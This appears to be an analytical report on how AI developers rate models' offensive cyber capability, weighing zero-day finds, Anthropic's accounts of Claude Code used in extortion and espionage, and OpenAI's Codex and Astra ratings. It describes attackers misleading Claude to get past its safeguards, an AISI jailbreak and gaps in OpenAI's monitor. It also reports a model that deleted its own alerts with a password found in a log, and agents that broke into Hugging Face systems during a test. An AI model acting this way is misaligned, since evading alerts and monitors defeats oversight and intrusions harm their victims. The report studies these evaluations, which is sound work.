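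The effect of this selection is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that a team has a 1% chance of finding a zero-day with a model below the threshold and a 4% chance with a model above it. If someone names one team in advance and that team succeeds, the success is four times as likely with the stronger model. Now suppose that 70 teams try independently and the public hears only that somebody succeeded. The chance of that is

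1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%

for the weaker model and

1 − 0.96^70 ≈ 94%

for the stronger one. The same kind of find is now less than twice as likely with the stronger model. With 300 teams, the chances are 95% and almost 100%, and the news that somebody found a flaw is close to worthless as evidence about the threshold.

By 2026, many people were searching for Linux kernel flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each kernel release had risen to nearly 2,000, after several years at roughly 500, as AI systems reported more of them. Finding a single kernel flaw with AI help was remarkable in May 2025, but a year later an observer could have learned very little about any particular model from such a find.

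### An update with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a find should move someone's opinion. Let T mean that the model has crossed the threshold and E be the evidence. Then

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × (1 − P(T))]

The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer trusts the developer's tests fairly well and starts with a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

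A lone find is very likely if the model has crossed it, say 0.95. Because so many people try, it is also fairly likely if the model hasn't, say 0.5. The result is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 17%

A systematic series of exploited flaws is less certain to appear even if the model has crossed the threshold, since somebody has to pay for it and publish it. Give that a probability of 0.5. But a model below the threshold would hardly ever produce one, so the other figure is 0.01:

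(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 85%

A series of zero-days is less likely than a single one whether the verdict is right or wrong, but it is much stronger evidence against the verdict. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between its likelihood if the verdict is wrong and its likelihood if the verdict is right. That ratio is 50 for the series and 1.9 for the single find.

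The starting point matters as well:

| Probability before the evidence | After a lone find | After a systematic series |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 17% | 85% |
| 30% | 45% | 96% |

With these numbers, a lack of reported zero-days would be more informative than a single report. If nobody found any, the 10% would fall to about 1%. In practice, the fall should be smaller, because attackers keep their finds secret and disclosure can take months.

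To judge ten finds, the observer needs to know how many attempts were made and whether a model below the threshold would produce fewer than ten from that many. If hundreds of people are searching, even such a model may produce ten. Multiplying by 1.9 again for every new find ignores the number of attempts, and would take the observer from 10% to almost 99% after ten finds.

### What a systematic series looks like

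In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents found 948 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million in model fees. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

The agents first chose promising parts of the kernel and looked for flaws there. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw, build an exploit and write a patch. People came in at the end, to review the results before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers. The Hacker News gives the numbers at each stage:

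| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Demonstrated leaks of protected information | 291 |
| Exploits giving full control | 948 |

The agents reproduced 75% of the suspected flaws, all within 30 hours, and built exploits that gave full control for 55% of those. Each exploit cost about $1,280 on average, excluding the time of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. OpenAI believes the agents also used at least ten new exploitation techniques.

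Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, adds that the agents tested their exploits against modern kernel defences. The exploits' main limitation is that an attacker would first need some access to the machine, so they cover one stage of an operation.

The result does not depend on a single target either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The Linux harness cannot explain the whole result, because GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many flaws in it as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166.

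The run does not contradict OpenAI's verdict, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that only selected security customers could use the model at first. The run would have refuted a rating below High, because it automated both discovery and exploitation on a large scale. Comparing the finds of 2025 with this run shows how far they fell short of a systematic series.

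### Three finds under the five tests

OpenAI had rated all three models in this table below High. In December 2025, a security researcher used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to find previously unknown flaws in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

| Test | o3 and the Linux kernel | GPT-5 in XBOW's agent | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and React |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located or exploited | Located | Exploited | Located; no takeover of a server |
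| Severity and defences | Disputed, from 4.7 to 8.8 out of 10; nobody tested it against the kernel's defences | Varied; included reading private files on live websites | Could disable a server or expose its source code |
| The human's share | Large: Heelan chose the code and recognised the true report | Smaller during a run: XBOW's software directed the agents and checked exploits | Large: the researcher guided the model over about a week |
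| Hit rate and cost | At least 1 in 100 runs; about 50 false reports for each true one | 79% of benchmark tasks | Unknown |
| Once or across many targets | Once | Many websites | Several flaws in one toolkit |
| Does it contradict "below High"? | No | Not clearly, but it comes closest | No |

Heelan's find falls well short of the High threshold because o3 neither worked alone nor exploited the flaw. The React finds fall short for similar reasons, but they are harder to judge without a hit rate.

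XBOW's results are a more serious challenge, since its agent found and exploited flaws on many live websites with little human help during a run. The results meet the vulnerability clause only if those flaws matter in real operations. A flaw in one company's website exposes that company, rather than the millions of machines that a Linux kernel flaw can expose. Anyone who counts the results against GPT-5's verdict has to apply the same standard to the older models in XBOW's agent. To settle the question, XBOW would need to publish how severe the flaws were, how many targets the agent failed to break into, and what its staff did for each target.

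## Weighing reported attacks: Claude and the intrusions of 2025

A zero-day is evidence that a model can help find flaws, but not that it can help carry out a whole operation against an owner who is trying to stop it. Real attacks by criminals and states can provide evidence about such operations that pre-release tests miss, because many simulated networks have no defenders. In 2025 Anthropic published accounts of two such attacks involving its own models, which readers can compare with its earlier verdicts.

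### The verdict on Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its policy had no cyber threshold, but in the models' system card Anthropic described two informal levels of concern. At the lower level, a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones work on a larger scale. At the higher level, it could do the same for sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", which leaves open whether they had reached the lower level.

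Each model had up to 30 attempts at each challenge:

| Type of challenge | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Exploiting programs | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Anthropic treated the network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, and no Claude model had solved one unassisted before. Failure after 30 attempts is some evidence that a model can't solve a challenge, but four challenges are a very small sample of the networks an attacker might face.

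Anthropic also ran Opus 4 on three larger simulated networks with Incalmo, a toolkit that carries out a model's broad instructions. It reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It did not test Sonnet 4, an important omission given how well that model did with Incalmo in Singer and colleagues' experiments.

*From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the outside company that helped test the models, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The successes in its table also add up to 31 and 25, but the challenges add up to 58, which would lower the success rates from 65% and 52% to 53% and 43%. Irregular found that small setbacks could derail both models. In one test, Sonnet 4 hit an error caused by a missing folder, created the folder, and then abandoned the plan that had required it.

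### The verdict on Sonnet 4.5

On September 29, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a more specific verdict. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* judged that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events. It also identified a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish.

The main evidence for that gap came from simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, on which each model had five attempts. At least one Claude model captured something important on four networks, but none did on five others.

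This time the models worked without Incalmo, because Anthropic thought they had improved enough to use ordinary tools. The results are a reasonable measure of what Sonnet 4.5 could do with such tools, but they are much weaker evidence of what an attacker with a good harness could do. Anthropic partly acknowledged this in the card, writing that larger token budgets, better harnesses and repeated attempts might already amount to "a sizable overhang", meaning ability that the tests had missed. In an accompanying article, Anthropic added that repeated attempts better represent a motivated attacker, and that even models several generations older performed impressively when allowed more than one try.

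Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero on the expert-level challenges Anthropic had developed with Irregular. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In some runs, the model listed a correct solution among several possibilities but never tried it.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

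In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published three months later, described a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state.

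| | Data extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Total unknown; Claude searched thousands of internet-facing devices for weak ones | About 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies |
| Successes | Potentially at least 17 organisations in a month | "A handful" that Anthropic confirmed |
| Claude's work | Every stage from reconnaissance to ransom notes; no percentage given | 80–90% of the tactical work |
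| Human work | One person directed the operation | People built the harness, chose the targets and approved the main steps |
| Claude's errors | Little detail | Exaggerated findings, passwords that did not work, public information presented as a discovery |

The espionage case is better evidence of ability because the attackers picked their targets in advance. If "a handful" means five, they succeeded against about 17% of their targets. The extortionist could choose whichever victims were easiest to break into, so 17 victims may represent a very low success rate.

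The extortionist's demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Claude analysed victims' finances to suggest the amounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

The spies' harness divided each intrusion into smaller tasks for several copies of Claude, tracked progress and connected the model to common security-testing programs. The operators also misled Claude about the work's purpose. According to Anthropic, they focused their development on connecting existing tools rather than inventing new attacks.

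In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. People also had to check Claude's results because it sometimes made them up, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

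### How autonomous the campaign was

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described much more human work in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that building the harness was the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". (The article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported that number as targets.)

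The 80–90% figure covers tactical work, so it leaves out the building of the harness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 30 intrusions took nine hours of Claude's work and one hour of human work. Claude's share would be 90%. If people had also spent 200 hours on the harness, its share of the whole would be

270 / (270 + 30 + 200) = 54%

With 300 targets and the same harness, the share would rise to about 84%. The human work in a harness therefore limits a first campaign much more than later, larger ones.

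Anthropic's descriptions of autonomy have also shifted. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude did the work at each stage and a person decided what came next, but readers can't tell from "end-to-end" which decisions the person made.

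Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let defenders recognise the attackers, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with. That may help those organisations, but it doesn't let the public check the claims.

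Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had intervened, or which tasks standard tools could have done without AI. If an ordinary scanner could have done half of Claude's work, the 80–90% figure would overstate how much the model added.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why the models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else gets much less out of them. But Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded, and most of the intrusions apparently failed. Singer and colleagues had also shown publicly that a harness could greatly improve Claude's results on simulated networks,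 so the attackers did not need a secret method.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Meta's Yann LeCun suggests that the people behind such warnings want regulation that favours them. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, although the report also showed that its safeguards had failed for a time. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could work, which is good evidence that the attack was automated, but conventional scanning programs are also that fast, so it is poor evidence of skill.

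### Comparing the incidents with the verdicts

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September, about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5. Its report doesn't name the model, but the attackers probably used an older one, so the Claude 4 verdict is the more direct comparison.

Read literally, that verdict still holds, because neither incident was a catastrophe. However, the threats Anthropic described at its lower level of concern included elite attackers running many more operations in parallel, possibly with an expert-designed harness. The espionage campaign closely resembles this, though it did less damage than the catastrophic attacks Anthropic had in mind. It is fairly strong evidence that the Claude 4 models, or one released soon after them, could help skilled attackers work on a larger scale.

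The Sonnet 4.5 verdict is harder to reconcile with the campaign. In the model's card, Anthropic cited feedback from expert testers that it could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that a model, probably an older one, had done most of the tactical work in real intrusions. Both statements can be true, because the card concerned a model with ordinary tools, while the spies had a custom harness and human supervisors. But real attackers can have both, so the card's test covered only part of the threat.

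Whether the campaign was "mostly autonomous" depends on how much the human approvals mattered. The campaign needed the operators' judgement if they often rejected invented passwords or stopped Claude from pursuing false leads, but it could have continued without them if they approved nearly everything, in which case the verdict would look wrong. Anthropic has not published how often the operators overruled Claude.

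Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* interprets the campaign as one in which Claude helped a skilled team rather than acting fully autonomously. Irregular tests models for Anthropic, so it isn't entirely independent, but its interpretation fits Klein's account. The paper also reports that success on Irregular's hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. These figures are averages across different models and harnesses, so they don't measure any single model's improvement, but they suggest that a verdict from May could be out of date by November.

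Beaumont was probably right that the techniques were familiar. This is a good argument against claims that Claude had invented a new kind of attack, but a poor defence of a verdict about scale, because an attacker who can run common techniques against 30 organisations with a fraction of the usual staff has gained a great deal.

### Faster and cheaper attacks in 2026

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It gave defenders advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and Martin (2026) quotes its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They used harnesses designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones.

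The AI agents were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without these harnesses, and they cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later harnesses might be stealthier. It said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would increase attacks on known flaws in unpatched systems. The agency took a similar view in its annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

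In early December, the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A step change in what models can do is consistent with a run of attacks that contain nothing new. An attacker who can get in through an old, unpatched flaw has no reason to spend money on a zero-day, so a lack of novel attacks is weak evidence that models can't produce them.

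Attacks may also lag behind capability. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

### Why harm is a poor measure of capability

The number of successful attacks depends on much more than the model's ability. In a simplified form,

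successful attacks = attempts × share that safeguards let through × success rate against the defences

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks with a weak model. Its safeguards let half of them through, and 2% of those succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks. They then attempt 1,000 more with a stronger model. Its safeguards let only 5% through, but 20% of those succeed, which again gives 10. The harm is the same, although an attempt that gets past the safeguards is ten times as likely to succeed with the stronger model.

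A developer can also prevent harm by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If no criminal ever attacks anyone with that model, the restrictions will have worked, and the lack of attacks will not be evidence that the model was weak. It is just as easy to overrate a model because of the harm done with it, since attackers can use a weak model to do serious damage to organisations that neglect basic security.

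The number of successful intrusions also depends partly on how soon Anthropic noticed the campaign, because it banned the spies' accounts as it identified them. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. A company that looks harder for misuse will also report more of it.

Anthropic's two reports would be much stronger evidence about its verdicts if they included the model's name, the number of failed intrusions and each time a person corrected Claude. Testers could then run the same model on a defended range with a similar harness, first with human approvals and then without.

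## Revising the verdict: OpenAI's Codex models and precautionary ratings

OpenAI raised its cyber capability ratings twice in 2026. In February, it began treating a model as High without firm evidence that it was, and in September it rated another model Critical. OpenAI published its test results each time, so readers can see which results changed the ratings and check for any sign that outsiders' findings influenced them.

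### A score that rose from 27% to 76%

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model designed for long coding tasks, below High but expected other models to cross the threshold soon (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025). The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that CTF scores had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with the new model.

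The challenges were probably much the same in both tests. OpenAI had replaced its CTF set in July, removing trivial tasks and adding recent ones. That change, rather than a loss of ability, probably explains why GPT-5's 27% was so far below o3's 59% on the professional challenges in April.

The harness was only partly the same. OpenAI gave both models the same kind of machine and tools and scored them the same way. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained for compaction, which means condensing the record of its work whenever its context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up. OpenAI let it continue through up to ten windows.

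OpenAI credited compaction with improving the CTF results but did not report a score without it, so the 49-point rise reflects both a better model and a longer working time. Compaction cannot explain the whole rise, because OpenAI also saw a sharp jump with GPT-5-Codex, an earlier model.

Outside testers found much less improvement. Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, without making full use of compaction, and found it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less capable. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. METR and Apollo Research tried compaction on tasks that did not involve hacking. METR saw no significant gain, and Apollo saw a slight, inconsistent one. Compaction may still matter more in hacking, where a model tries many commands that produce long output.

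OpenAI included Irregular's conclusion that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion only weakly supports a below-High verdict, because the test made little use of the model's main new ability.

### Why 76% was not enough

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested the first skill with the CTFs, the second with a cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. In CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit each flaw remotely, without the source code or a description of the flaw, and its score was its success rate on a single attempt.

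GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's pass marks on both the CTFs and CVE-Bench. On the cyber range, it passed six of the eight scenarios OpenAI tried, partly completed another and failed the most complex one. OpenAI did not publish the pass marks, but it said that reaching them indicated "potentially High" capability, so a model that reached all of them might still be below High.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews such evidence, agreed that the model was below High. It also recommended harder tests, faster investment in safeguards and better elicitation by outside testers.

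### What MacPherson found in React

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in December 2025 to study React2Shell. React2Shell is a critical flaw in React Server Components, the parts of the React website toolkit that run on a server.

MacPherson first asked the model to examine React2Shell's patch and identify the flaw it repaired. This failed, as did many rounds of further prompting. He then took the model through an expert's usual procedure of setting up a local copy to test, working out where an attacker might get in, and feeding those places large amounts of malformed input. While trying to reproduce React2Shell, the model found unexpected behaviour, and investigating it led to a new discovery.

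The model did much of the technical work, but only after MacPherson gave it a method. He also used other coding agents, and OpenAI doesn't say what each contributed.

OpenAI's account refers to "previously unknown vulnerabilities", which makes the find sound larger than the public record supports. The advisory from React (2025) credits MacPherson with one flaw, CVE-2025-55183, which was rated medium severity (5.3 out of 10) and could expose a website's source code. It affected only sites whose code was written in a certain way, and it could reveal passwords written into the source code but not those the site loaded while running. The advisory credits other researchers with reporting the more severe flaws, which were rated 7.5 and could make a server hang. None of the flaws let an attacker run code on the server.

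The dates don't quite match either. OpenAI says the process took a week, but React dates MacPherson's report to December 3, the same week React2Shell became public, so some of the work may have come after the report.

The React team also notes that a critical flaw often leads researchers to others, because they examine the surrounding code. MacPherson was therefore searching in a promising place, as were several other people. His find shows that the model could help an expert, but falls far short of OpenAI's High threshold.

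### The same verdict for GPT-5.2-Codex

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2-Codex on December 18, it cited MacPherson's find as an example of its models' growing cyber capability. It again rated the new model below High. The model's card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), does not mention the find.

GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on CTFs than any previous OpenAI model, and OpenAI based its rating mainly on the model being inconsistent. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks.

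This is a good argument about whole operations, since a failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders. It is weaker for the vulnerability clause, because an attacker can test a private copy of a program and fail without alerting anyone.

The range results were also mixed. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and one of its successes came through a route OpenAI had not intended. But a pass required only one success in 16 trials, so a difference of one scenario is weak evidence that the newer model was worse.

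In Irregular's tests, with compaction and up to 1,000 turns per challenge, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 79% in simulated network attacks and 80% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had averaged 37% and 41%, although its test included easy challenges and the later one did not. The model and the test conditions had both changed, so the rise doesn't show how much Irregular had underestimated the earlier model. GPT-5.2-Codex still solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, in which a model has to plan an attack of several stages and recover from setbacks.

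### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced the first launch that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but the model had passed all three tests, and the company could no longer rule out that it was High. OpenAI now called the pass marks for these tests "canary thresholds".

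| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Rating | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |
| Professional CTFs | 76% | Higher | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | No figure in the text | 87% | 90% |
| Range: the 11 scenarios used in December | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Range: all 15 scenarios used in February | 9 | 8 | 12 |

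The CTFs cannot explain the change of rating, because the two newer models did equally well on them. Their CVE-Bench scores differed by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI said in December that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of the CVE-Bench threshold. If neither that score nor the threshold changed afterwards, the threshold was between 87% and 90%.

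The clearest improvement was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of the four new scenarios while both older Codex models failed all four. In one, the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its flaw and take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found mistakes in the tests. In one scenario, it triggered too many alerts, then found a password in a log and used it to delete them. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

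Irregular's results did not show a comparable jump. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% in simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two in different harnesses, so the scores don't establish that GPT-5.2 Thinking was better. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the longer scenarios. The evidence supported OpenAI's uncertainty better than a firm claim that the model had reached High capability.

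### How the burden of proof moved

A developer can require proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or proof that it is not dangerous before leaving them out. These rules differ only when the evidence is unclear, in which case only the second requires safeguards.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might prefer the second rule. Let p be the probability that the model is High, L the harm expected from releasing a High model without safeguards, s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards to legitimate users. The safeguards are worth having if

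p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 20 times C. If the safeguards prevented all the harm, they would be worthwhile whenever p was above 5%. If they prevented half of it, p would have to be above 10%. Both thresholds are far below the probability at which anyone would say the model had been shown to be High.

OpenAI moved only part of the way to the second rule. Uncertainty triggered the safeguards only if a model passed all three canary tests, so failing one was enough to clear it. If a model that really is High had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all three about 73% of the time (0.9^3) and be cleared by mistake the other 27%. The real error rate could be higher or lower, because the results of the three tests are probably related and nobody knows the true chances of passing.

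OpenAI defended its rule by saying that a model cannot have High capability without passing all three tests. This is reasonable only if the tests bring out nearly everything the model can do. A model that is good at finding zero-days but bad at moving through a network might fail the cyber range test and still meet the vulnerability clause.

Uncertainty about a model's abilities did not automatically lead OpenAI to apply full safeguards to internal use. The company said its framework's wording wrongly suggested that every High model needed safeguards for internal use, when it had meant to require them only if the model could also work by itself over long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it also had no robust test of the ability.

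### What the safeguards cost users

OpenAI gave logged-in users access to the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but monitored what they did. People who often used it for legitimate but risky work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, had to verify their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI could send other suspicious requests to a less capable model or restrict a user's account.

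The monitor often raised false alarms on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model responses it flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. These figures don't measure how often the monitor interrupted ordinary work, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block low-risk uses. False alarms also gave reviewers more to read, which could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

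The monitor also missed 22% of the dangerous prompts in the same test. AISI took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards) that worked on 77.8% of OpenAI's test requests within 200 tries. In the calculation above, s is therefore well below 1 against a skilled attacker, although OpenAI could still detect and ban some of those who succeeded.

The restrictions may also make verdicts harder to check. Looking for security flaws resembles an attack, so a researcher without trusted access may get a weaker model or a refusal. A lack of outside finds would then be less reassuring.

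### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the Critical threshold in August 2026. It wrote on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On September 1, it wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Press reports differ mainly because they describe Astra's rating at different dates. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) used the "cannot rule out" wording in August. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) appeared after the September statement. The rating was precautionary for 25 days, until OpenAI had enough evidence to make a positive claim.

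OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out that evidence. OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because the newest models solved nearly everything in them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of this may have come from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another that it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the test.

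In the most relevant experiments, Astra received the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and was asked to break into them. It could use up to 64 subordinate agents. Security experts supervised, but OpenAI forbade them to suggest ideas or steer the research, so the results involved much less human help than MacPherson's find.

Astra took control through the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

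These experiments are strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days without guidance, but weaker evidence that it could do so in many hardened critical systems, as the threshold requires. In Irregular's tests, which covered more targets, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different standards for "hardened", as well as different harnesses and budgets.

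This rating required more of OpenAI than the High rating had, because Critical models need safeguards during development too. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face systems during a hacking test, but that pause was unrelated to Astra's rating.

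OpenAI expected users to face more friction at first than it ultimately intended. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while tasks run through OpenAI's developer interface would stop.

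### Whether outside finds changed the ratings

OpenAI's statements don't show that an independent find caused it to change a rating. MacPherson's find came about two months before the High rating, but OpenAI cited only the three canary tests to explain that rating. OpenAI also already knew about the find when it rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

OpenAI's preparations had also started earlier. The Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and stronger safeguards in November. On December 10, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. React published the flaw MacPherson had found the next day. OpenAI might have heard about the flaw privately before then, but it gave the rising CTF scores as its reason for planning this way.

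Some outside testers had early access. Before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used it to find new bugs in open and closed software, some of which took more than 50 million tokens to find. OpenAI reported this in its discussion of safeguards rather than among its reasons for the rating. OpenAI's evidence about Astra's capabilities does include Irregular's zero-days, but OpenAI had arranged those tests and doesn't say how much the results counted in its decision.

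The advisory group also considers evidence that OpenAI does not list, so an outsider's discovery could have influenced the group without appearing in a card. But in every case, OpenAI gave the higher rating to a new model. Its February card still describes the earlier models as missing at least one of the marks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model MacPherson used, kept its rating.

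## Designing pre-release tests that come closer to what outsiders achieve

Since OpenAI left its older models' ratings alone, outsiders' finds matter most for how developers test the next model. A developer that wants its tests to come closer to outsiders' results can work through eight steps:

1. Name the attacker that the test represents.
2. Give the model that attacker's tools.
3. Match the attacker's attempts and spending.
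4. Include open-ended searches of real software.
5. Ask outsiders to beat the score.
6. Add a margin for later gains.
7. State in advance which result would reverse the verdict.
8. Retest after release when a better harness or a serious find appears.

### The attacker and the tools

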